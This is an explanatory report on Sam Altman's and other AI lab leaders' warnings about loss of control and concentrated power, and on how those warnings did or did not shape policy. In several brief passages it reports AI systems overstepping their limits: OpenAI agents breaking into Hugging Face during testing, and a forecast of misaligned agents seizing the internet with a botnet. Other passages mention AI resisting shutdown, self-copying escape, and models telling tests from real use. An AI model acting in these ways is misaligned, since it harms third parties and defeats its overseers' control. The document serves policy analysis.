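# Sam Altman's warnings about losing control of AI, and whether lab leaders' alarms change policy

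## What a lab chief's warning is and how it could change policy

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since 2015 he has said publicly that artificial intelligence could go very badly for humanity, and the heads of several competing companies now say much the same. While their companies continue to build more powerful systems, they have also asked governments for rules. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports, for example, that Altman welcomed a federal framework for AI safety in September 2026.

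In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher, a system that would take over more and more of the research that improves AI. The company expects that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have also proposed an international organisation that could slow work on the most advanced models when safety falls behind. This proposal is in tension with the company's own ambitions, as The Decoder observed in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

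OpenAI holds both positions because, it says, it believes it needs AI systems working alongside its human researchers to make enough progress on alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Competition is another reason, since a company that stops alone lets its rivals take the lead, while a rule would hold all of them back. Sceptics suspect self-interest, because warning of an enormous danger also implies that the product is enormously powerful, and a firm that helps write the rules may write them to suit itself. Outsiders cannot determine what Altman privately believes. They can more easily investigate whether the warnings changed what governments did, because requests, bills and orders leave a public record.

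### The labs and the two dangers

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk. A lab chief's warning is a public statement by one of these people that AI, including their own company's, could cause a catastrophe. It usually comes with a request to government. It differs from a professor's warning because the speaker knows things that outsiders do not, stands to gain or lose a great deal of money from the response, and could act on the warning without anyone's permission.

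*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman named two dangers in September 2026: that humans lose control of AI, and that AI puts enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that shape important outcomes. Researchers disagree about how severe the loss must be for the term to apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside human control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh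 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a much lower threshold, which a system meets if it operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard they are to stop. The lowest category, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A legal duty to report loss of control would produce a steady flow of reports under the senators' wording and very few under the Singapore wording. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will lead to false alarms that discredit the subject.

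Most of these definitions describe an AI escaping human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a broader definition, in which people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI sufficiently disrupts what they rely on to guide their decisions. A lab chief who warns of "losing control of the future" could mean either.

Concentration of power is the danger that one person, company or country uses AI to dominate everyone else. This could happen even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman argued that spreading AI widely was the only fair and safe way forward and that centralising it could lead to ruin, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*.

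Loss of control and concentrated power call for different policies. The obvious guard against loss of control is to limit the most capable systems to a few closely watched organizations, but that concentrates power. Giving everyone access spreads power but makes the systems harder to monitor. A lab can therefore cite one danger to support a rule and the other to oppose it. Altman has spoken of a "narrow middle path" between the two dangers.

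### The kinds of rule at stake

Since "regulation" covers very different things, a company can truthfully support it and still fight a particular bill. Five kinds of measure recur in the disputes over frontier AI:

- Licensing forbids a company to build or release a model without official permission. Nuclear power works this way in the United States, where nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
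- Testing before release obliges a developer to examine a model for dangers, or to let outsiders examine it, before the public can use it. Clinical trials of new medicines are the familiar case. If officials can block the release because of the results, the test has become a licence.
- A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, and leaves them free to release what they like. California's Senate Bill 53 makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", a category that includes loss of control.
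- Preemption is a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A federal statute that barred states from regulating frontier models would cancel California's reporting duty, whether or not Congress put anything in its place.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for security risks before releasing them.

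At the start of 2026, most AI risk management was still voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. A warning that led to a licensing requirement would therefore have changed far more than one that led to another voluntary commitment.

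### Four routes from a warning to a rule

A warning may change what officials spend their time on. Governments face many more problems than they can attend to, and *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews a large literature on why some get attention and others do not. That literature includes the "problem broker", political scientist Åsa Knaggård's term for someone who works to have a matter recognised as a public problem without necessarily proposing a solution. A lab chief is well placed to do this. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews with AI policy experts in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), more than any other channel.

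Attention to a problem does not always produce a law, however. Some of the scholars Signé reviews distinguish an "agenda window", in which a problem and a proposal come together, from a later "decision window", in which vetoes, party numbers and bargaining determine whether anyone adopts the proposal. Signé also reports Daniel Schiff's finding that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when people were discussing the technology's economic side, but not when they were discussing its ethical implications. A warning about human extinction might therefore get its author a hearing without changing policy.

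Lab chiefs can also give officials new information. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave society exposed. Outside testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes insiders' knowledge more valuable, but it also gives companies more to gain by withholding it. In nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts brought up how companies manage information. One example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Test results, incident reports and internal forecasts are much more useful to officials than a general statement that AI is dangerous, but companies decide for themselves which of these to release.

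A warning can also make regulation more respectable. A legislator who proposes rules against runaway AI risks looking foolish, but less so after the people who build it have said the danger is real. Seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on status, including elected officials' wish to be seen near a fashionable technology executive. Opponents of regulation can benefit just as much, since an executive who dismisses the danger can also claim to know how the machines work. And politicians may care more about voters than about executives. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that politicians claim to lead but typically follow the voters, and move fast once they see where the voters are. If Lehane is right, a warning makes regulation easier for politicians to support mostly by first changing public opinion.

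The last route is a bargain, in which a company offers to accept some duty, or to help make it work, in return for something such as a single federal standard in place of many state ones. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do. That spares them new costs and makes competitors meet the same standard. In such a case, the company uses the warning to explain why a deal is needed and the offer to persuade policymakers.

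These routes would leave different traces. If a warning worked through the agenda, hearings and draft bills should follow, though perhaps no law. If it worked through information, officials should cite facts that the lab disclosed. If it worked by making a position respectable, politicians who had avoided that position should quote the lab chief to defend it. If it worked through a bargain, the rule's text should resemble the company's offer.

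### Focusing events as the main rival explanation

Governments often act after something has gone wrong, regardless of who warned them beforehand. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) recount in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* how the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects and deaths in the 1960s, and how the scandal transformed the rules for testing medicines before sale. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that pushes a problem onto the political agenda.

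The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda in Washington. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should fix, the policy stream of proposals, and the politics stream of elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people with a proposal ready can push it through. A disaster can open such a window.

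Thomas Birkland later made the idea narrower and easier to test. By the definition quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention, but they seldom change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.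 DeLeo and colleagues add that single events tend not to open policy windows and that experience with a problem usually has to build up first.

AI fits this theory imperfectly. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, although it was a product release and did no sudden damage in any one place. Birkland's definition does allow for near misses, since an event can count if it reveals harm still to come. DeLeo and colleagues also note that statistics can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does if they worsen fast enough, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A run of startling results from new AI models might have the same effect.

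The main difficulty in crediting the warnings with a policy change is timing. Altman has been warning since 2015, and a warning repeated for years cannot by itself explain why a government acts in one particular month. Either the warning changed (a more specific request, a different audience) or something else did. Both can also contribute, as when an incident creates an opening for policy and the people who have been warning for years tell officials what it means and hand them a proposal. Large technology companies are unusually well equipped to do this. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) argue in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* that such companies play roles across all of Kingdon's streams, while an ordinary advocate has to wait for the streams to meet.

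That reach is one reason people suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve itself, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Captured rules may be so strict that only the biggest companies can comply, or so weak that they constrain nobody.

### The questions to put to each episode

Lab chiefs' warnings reached legislators, regulators or presidents in six episodes, from the requests for licensing in 2023 to a White House accord in September 2026. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence.

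A lab chief's request for a licensing agency can succeed or fail, but a request for "guardrails" is too vague to judge. Axios made the cynical point that AI companies can propose sweeping ideas they know will go nowhere and later say they warned Washington.

Whether a warning changed policy depends on what the government did and when. A hearing, a promise and an enforceable duty are different results, and a warning can't have caused an action that came before it. Even a new statute may change little, since, as DeLeo and colleagues note, many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing institutions.

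An incident is the first alternative explanation to look for, but an election, a shift in the polls or lobbying by other companies might also explain the result.

It also matters what the company did once a concrete rule was proposed. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so public support is weak evidence of what a firm will accept. Opposing a single bill does not prove bad faith, because the bill may be a poor one. It is more telling which alternative the company backed, and whether that alternative would have required anything new of it.

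## What Altman and other lab chiefs have said, 2015 to 2026

### The post of 14 September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Altman endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. In a post on X on Monday 14 September, he explained what he meant by slowing down. He wrote that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly": loss of control and concentration of power. He called losing control unacceptable and declared OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity". If one person or company used a very powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else, he wrote, the results "could be extremely dystopian", as Scribner quotes him.

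Altman began by arguing, as Kanchwala recounts in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that people deserve confidence that American AI companies will act responsibly, and that recent rapid progress made this more pressing. He thought earlier safety frameworks had been useful in their time but dealt mainly with the release of finished models and covered little of how labs develop them. A model can do damage before it is released. Axios reported that during testing that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

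OpenAI had therefore begun to write a "safety case" before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by earning rewards for success at tasks. Two weeks after the post, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI defined safety cases as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. In September 2026, OpenAI was writing the safety cases for its own models and was still working out the standard they should meet.

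Altman also wanted shared industry standards for misalignment and monitoring, and said he was excited by ideas like independent auditors. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not want to wait for one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, Altman did not think the labs needed the antitrust exemption that Amodei had requested so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. Altman wrote that "pacing" meant accepting slower progress than a lab could otherwise make, not stopping, since safety cases and monitoring take resources. He thought no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. He thought government help was most clearly needed in international matters.

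Most of these measures guard against loss of control. Developers use a safety case to assess whether a model will behave as they intend, and monitoring to catch the moments when it doesn't. Neither would stop a lab from gathering power with a model that obeys it perfectly. Outside auditors might help somewhat if they could see what a lab was using its models for. Altman's "narrow middle path" requires that no single lab or country accumulate outsized power, but he gave far less detail on how to prevent that than on how to train a model safely.

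### From the first blog posts to the licensing request

Altman published two blog posts on machine intelligence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, while he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, without caring much about them either way, than to do so out of malice. He noted that programs often reach their goals in ways their authors did not predict.

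He also wanted governments to regulate the technology. He suggested that, beyond some checkpoint, the rules might confine development to computers cut off from the internet, require outside reviews of parts of the code, and require human approval for each step of software's self-improvement. The last proposal addressed a worry that would dominate the debate in 2026, that AI would improve itself faster than people could check it.

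In private, Altman was less hopeful about holding the technology back. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. A month later he proposed a lab that would use the first general AI for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. They show that the founders feared concentrated power from the beginning, and that this fear gave them a reason to build AI as well as to worry about it.

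Altman also said in 2015 that AI would probably destroy the world, but that before then "there'll be great companies", a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. It reads like a joke and is poor evidence of how likely Altman thought a catastrophe was. A year later he suggested a different remedy to *The New Yorker*. He said people and AI should merge, because otherwise one would enslave the other. Torres (2026), in *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, takes this as a sign that Altman wants to become an AI himself. A merger would not require legislation, and Altman has rarely raised the idea in his appeals to governments.

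Altman's warnings reached a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a January 2023 interview he said the worst case was "lights out for all of us", which described an outcome but not its probability. He added that he worried more about accidental misuse in the short term, and that he would like to see much more work on safety and alignment.

Altman's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) He also suggested that labs might at some point need independent review before they train new systems, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power they use. In May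 he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence.

### The turn to wide access

Altman's forecasts became bolder over the next two years. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". That November he described how developers might settle what values such a system should have. Fortune (2024) reported that an AI would talk with each person for a couple of hours about their values, then look for a compromise, since it could not please everyone all the time. This would give the public a say without a vote or a regulator, though the company running the conversations would presumably also decide how to combine the answers.

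By May 2025 Altman was warning senators against heavy rules. In a June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that developers should first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He would warn of that concentration in almost the same words in September 2026. The essay presented alignment as a problem to finish before a wide release, but did not suggest that labs might have to slow down to finish it.

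He gave a fuller list of dangers that July, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. He described "three scary categories", as quoted by Gomez in *AI's Three Dark Paths*. A bad actor might get superintelligence before others could defend themselves, and use it to make a biological weapon or attack the power grid. An AI might resist people who tried to switch it off. Or people might lose control in a broader sense, with AI taking over by accident and without hostile intent as they came to rely on it for decisions. Altman mentioned young people who told him they could not make any decision without consulting ChatGPT, and imagined a president who follows an AI's advice without fully understanding it, because the advice is always better.

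This gradual transfer of decisions to AI is hard to regulate because each handover may be sensible on its own. Altman recommends wide access to AI as a safeguard against concentrated power. Giving everyone an excellent adviser would prevent a monopoly on advice, but it may also lead more people to stop deciding for themselves.

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Altman argued against centralising AI and said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate it. He thought data centres might hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by late 2028. Tech Newsday, in *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, reports that he found AI development faster than he had expected and called the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

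Two months later he published five principles for OpenAI. Under one of them, democratisation, he wanted wide access to AI and wider participation in decisions about it, according to Tech2. He conceded that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some user empowerment for greater resilience against harm, The Decoder reported. His example was GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI was at first reluctant to release. The fears turned out to be overblown, but the episode led OpenAI to release systems gradually. In June he and Jakub Pachocki went further and called broadly distributed power "the safer future", in the same OpenAI post where they said powerful systems must stay under human control.

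Altman sounded most optimistic in July 2026, when he said on a podcast that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'*. He still warned of danger, but part of the danger he described was what his rivals wanted to do. In the same podcast, he called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. The month before, Anthropic had called for the leading labs to find a coordinated way to pause.

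### August to November 2026

By mid-August OpenAI had paused its largest training run after the Hugging Face breach. Altman told *TIME* that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", in an interview that Forkast quotes. Five days later, on 23 August, he was again worrying about a handful of companies controlling AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes his argument to the podcaster David Senra. Altman said some people are so frightened of AI escaping control that they feel a need to protect the world and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which could leave AI under the control of a few companies.

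SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. Whoever its target was, the argument has some force, since emergency powers can outlast an emergency and a licence to build AI is worth a great deal to its holder. But Altman heads one of the few companies that might hold such power, and the argument also suits a company that would rather not have a regulator. In the same interview he admitted he had misjudged the timing of AI's economic effects. He had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 in 2023, and now thought businesses' slowness to change was making the transition smoother.

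On 2 September he told Axios at a meeting of G20 technology ministers, "I don't want to go too doomer here." He said that AI had so far gone better than people expected and that OpenAI's leaders were "pragmatic centrists". He also said that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", that companies were in unknown waters, and that OpenAI's pace would probably depend on progress in alignment and safety from then on. Asked what had changed, he played down the Hugging Face breach and pointed to how quickly models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities.

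That answer bears on whether the breach was a focusing event. Altman had a reason to play down the breach, since the agents were OpenAI's. He was celebrating the singularity in July and accepting a slower pace by early September, which is consistent with the breach having mattered more than he said. But he also faced pressure from inside the industry. According to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing, and days later Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs. Outsiders can't separate the effect of this pressure from that of the breach.

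He repeated both dangers in November on a podcast with Raj Shamani. He said people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to systems far more capable than they are, "and we can't get it back". TechRadar quotes the passage in *'We can't get it back'*. "Intentionally" covers people who hand over control because it suits them, a possibility he had already raised in his example of the president and the chatbot. Because he describes the loss as irreversible, his usage is also close to the strictest definitions of loss of control.

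On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). This was a real change of view for Altman, who in June 2025 had written as though superintelligence could go ahead once alignment was solved.

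It is also hard to turn into a rule, because there is no agreed measure of how intelligent a system is relative to people, and models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A regulator can, by contrast, count the computing power a lab uses or the days it waits between training runs. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman and Brockman still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it is unclear how soon the limits would constrain development. Landymore was unimpressed that the head of one of the largest labs was calling for someone to restrain it.

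The dangers Altman names barely changed between 2015 and 2026. His view of their timing changed a great deal, from distant in 2015 to a few thousand days away in 2024 and already arriving in 2026. He did not grow steadily gloomier, and in September 2026 he still thought things had gone well so far. The remedies he proposed changed most, though not in one direction. He called for outside review before training in 2023, gave it less emphasis while he was stressing access and light rules, and returned to it in 2026 in the form of safety cases and auditors. Because the dangers he named stayed much the same, they cannot explain these shifts by themselves. Over the same years, the models' capabilities, the government in Washington and competitors' proposals all changed.

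### Where the other leaders disagree

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three frontier labs therefore agreed early on that the danger was real. They have differed more over how likely it is, how to reduce it and who should be in charge in the meantime.

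Amodei has written the most systematic account, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In it, he compared the arrival of powerful AI to a turbulent rite of passage and doubted that society's institutions were mature enough for the "almost unimaginable power" it would bring. He sorted the dangers into five groups. AI systems might act against people's wishes, individuals might use them to cause mass destruction, and governments or companies might use them to seize power. Even if none of this happened, AI could badly disrupt the economy, or change life so fast that it caused unforeseen harms.

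His remedies included better methods for training models to have stable good values, research into what happens inside them, and laws, starting with transparency requirements. He wanted democracies to deny China advanced chips to keep autocracies from using AI to dominate others. He also thought AI companies, including his own, could seize power. At that time he thought stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because other companies or authoritarian countries would continue.

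Eight months later, Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He was also more precise than Altman about what might go wrong and when. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary on the essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A dated forecast like this can turn out to be wrong, which makes it more informative than an undated warning. The year before, Amodei had also put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, a personal judgement that no existing method can check.

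The two men's proposals of 30 November differ in a similar way. Amodei promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research into making later models more capable. Reece thinks Amodei cares more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman care more about how much smarter than people it should become. A waiting period is easier to verify than a ceiling on intelligence, but it would only delay a superintelligence that nobody could control. A ceiling would prevent one, provided someone could work out how to measure it.

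Hassabis has been more guarded. In 2025 he called the chance of catastrophe non-zero and probably non-negligible, but declined to be more precise. He has long favoured international scientific cooperation in the last stages before AGI. In September 2026 he also supported Amodei's call, though "more cautiously" than Altman or Musk, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

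Musk has warned about AI for longer than any of them and has been the least consistent in acting on his warnings. In 2014 he compared building AI to summoning a demon. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems, and he founded xAI the same year. He responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that he gave up nothing by saying so. His fear of concentrated power at first focused on Hassabis. In a 2017 email that also came out in the lawsuit, two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman, reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared this fear, so they would not accept a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

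Each of these leaders saw why the others should not have sole control of AI, and each ended up running or helping to run a lab that might gain that control. Competition between them limits the power of any one leader, but it also creates the race that several of them say they fear.

Jensen Huang rejects much of this. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models. In Paris in June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and characterised Amodei as believing that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thinks safe development happens in the open, where others can inspect it. In January 2026 he said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories, and that companies asking governments for more regulation had a conflict of interest. Nvidia has a conflict of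 interest too, since a slowdown in AI training would probably reduce its sales.

His claim about openness, however, relates to a practical disagreement over who should hold the technology. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic declined to endorse this in July 2026 and, as of that August, had never released such a model. Open weights spread power more widely than any other policy discussed here, but a developer cannot recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September 2026, so one can support open models without dismissing the danger as Huang does.

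Altman's position lies in between. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed. The broad access he recommends therefore mostly means that many people can use OpenAI's models on terms that OpenAI sets, which spreads control less widely than the benefits of AI.

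## The 2023 requests for licensing in Washington and lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman asked a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, testified with him. Altman could propose his own rule in Washington, but the European Union already had a draft law on AI that OpenAI had to respond to.

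### The three-part plan

Altman's request became firmer over the course of the hearing. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain threshold of capabilities. Registration is much weaker than licensing because officials learn who is building a model but gain no power to stop it. He set out the full plan only when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. The exchange is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

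Altman said he would first form a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He would then write safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency alone decided whether a model met the standards.

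The test for self-copying addresses loss of control directly, because a developer cannot easily switch off a model that has copied itself to machines outside the developer's control. Otherwise Altman said little about the danger he had written about in 2015. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's old line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that it was the industry causing "significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. Near the end he said it was appropriate that the senators had spent most of the hearing on current risks, but asked them to make time for more capable systems too.

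Altman wanted the licence to apply to very few companies. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law should define what it covered, Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model. The threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, though he admitted this was harder to write. A model that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents might need a licence. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects with less capable models would come under a different framework.

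Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the dangers of creating a new agency. Altman said that American companies might slow down so much that China overtook them, and that the rules might be too burdensome for smaller companies, though not for one like OpenAI. He said the regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

This exemption weakens the simplest version of the charge that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors, which the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made later that year. Under Altman's plan, a small company could have started without a licence, but it would have needed one on reaching the frontier, when it would also have begun to threaten OpenAI.

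Altman did not want a pause. When Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He wanted standards that a model must meet, and said it was unclear what would happen after the six months ended. He did expect developers to one day find something they did not understand and need to stop.

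### How the senators responded

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic because he could not remember large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and asked the witnesses whether they wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said no, which Graham found hard to believe. Her reason was that IBM wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and to leave the underlying technology alone.

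Some senators had wanted regulation before Altman asked for it. In his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal called for mandatory testing, disclosure of known risks and access for independent researchers. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Altman gave these senators support and a specific policy tool, licensing. He may have made more difference to Graham, whose party usually opposes new agencies, but Graham made the nuclear comparison without prompting.

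The objections were mostly about whether an agency would work. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that he would rather let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow. He supported an agency but also warned that companies could capture it, leading to rules that look like action, achieve nothing and burden small firms so much that only big ones survive. Blumenthal said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise.

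Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. She pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed, and said the licence was for the systems that would come as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. So OpenAI's existing products might never have needed a licence.

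Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried about a handful of companies controlling AI. Altman saw danger in this but also a benefit, because a government has fewer developers to watch if only a few can build the most capable models. He thought there would still be enough developers to give consumers a choice. In his view, then, concentration could help somewhat to prevent loss of control. Three years later, he named concentration as one of the two ways AI could go very badly.

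Blumenthal ended by saying that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then dislike every rule proposed. But he sensed that the witnesses were sincere. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, also said that Altman was sincere.

ChatGPT probably did more than any warning to bring about the hearing. Altman had been warning about AI for eight years by the time he testified, but Hawley said the subcommittee could not have held the hearing even a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". The warnings did help to determine who testified. Blumenthal told Altman that senators had invited him because he had drawn attention to the pitfalls of AI as well as its promise.

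### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI systems could conceivably outperform experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should eventually answer to an international authority. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.

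The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they could deploy a system, and set how securely they must keep it. OpenAI thought the authority could track computing power and energy use, the nearest equivalents in AI to the uranium that nuclear inspectors can look for. Altman had told Durbin at the hearing that calling for such a body "sounds naive", but he thought it workable because few companies make the necessary chips and the United States has power over them.

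Altman and his co-authors also wanted the leading projects to coordinate. Governments could merge them into a single project, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. The second idea is close to what Altman called pacing in 2026. In 2023 he and his co-authors presented it as one future possibility and did not offer to adopt it.

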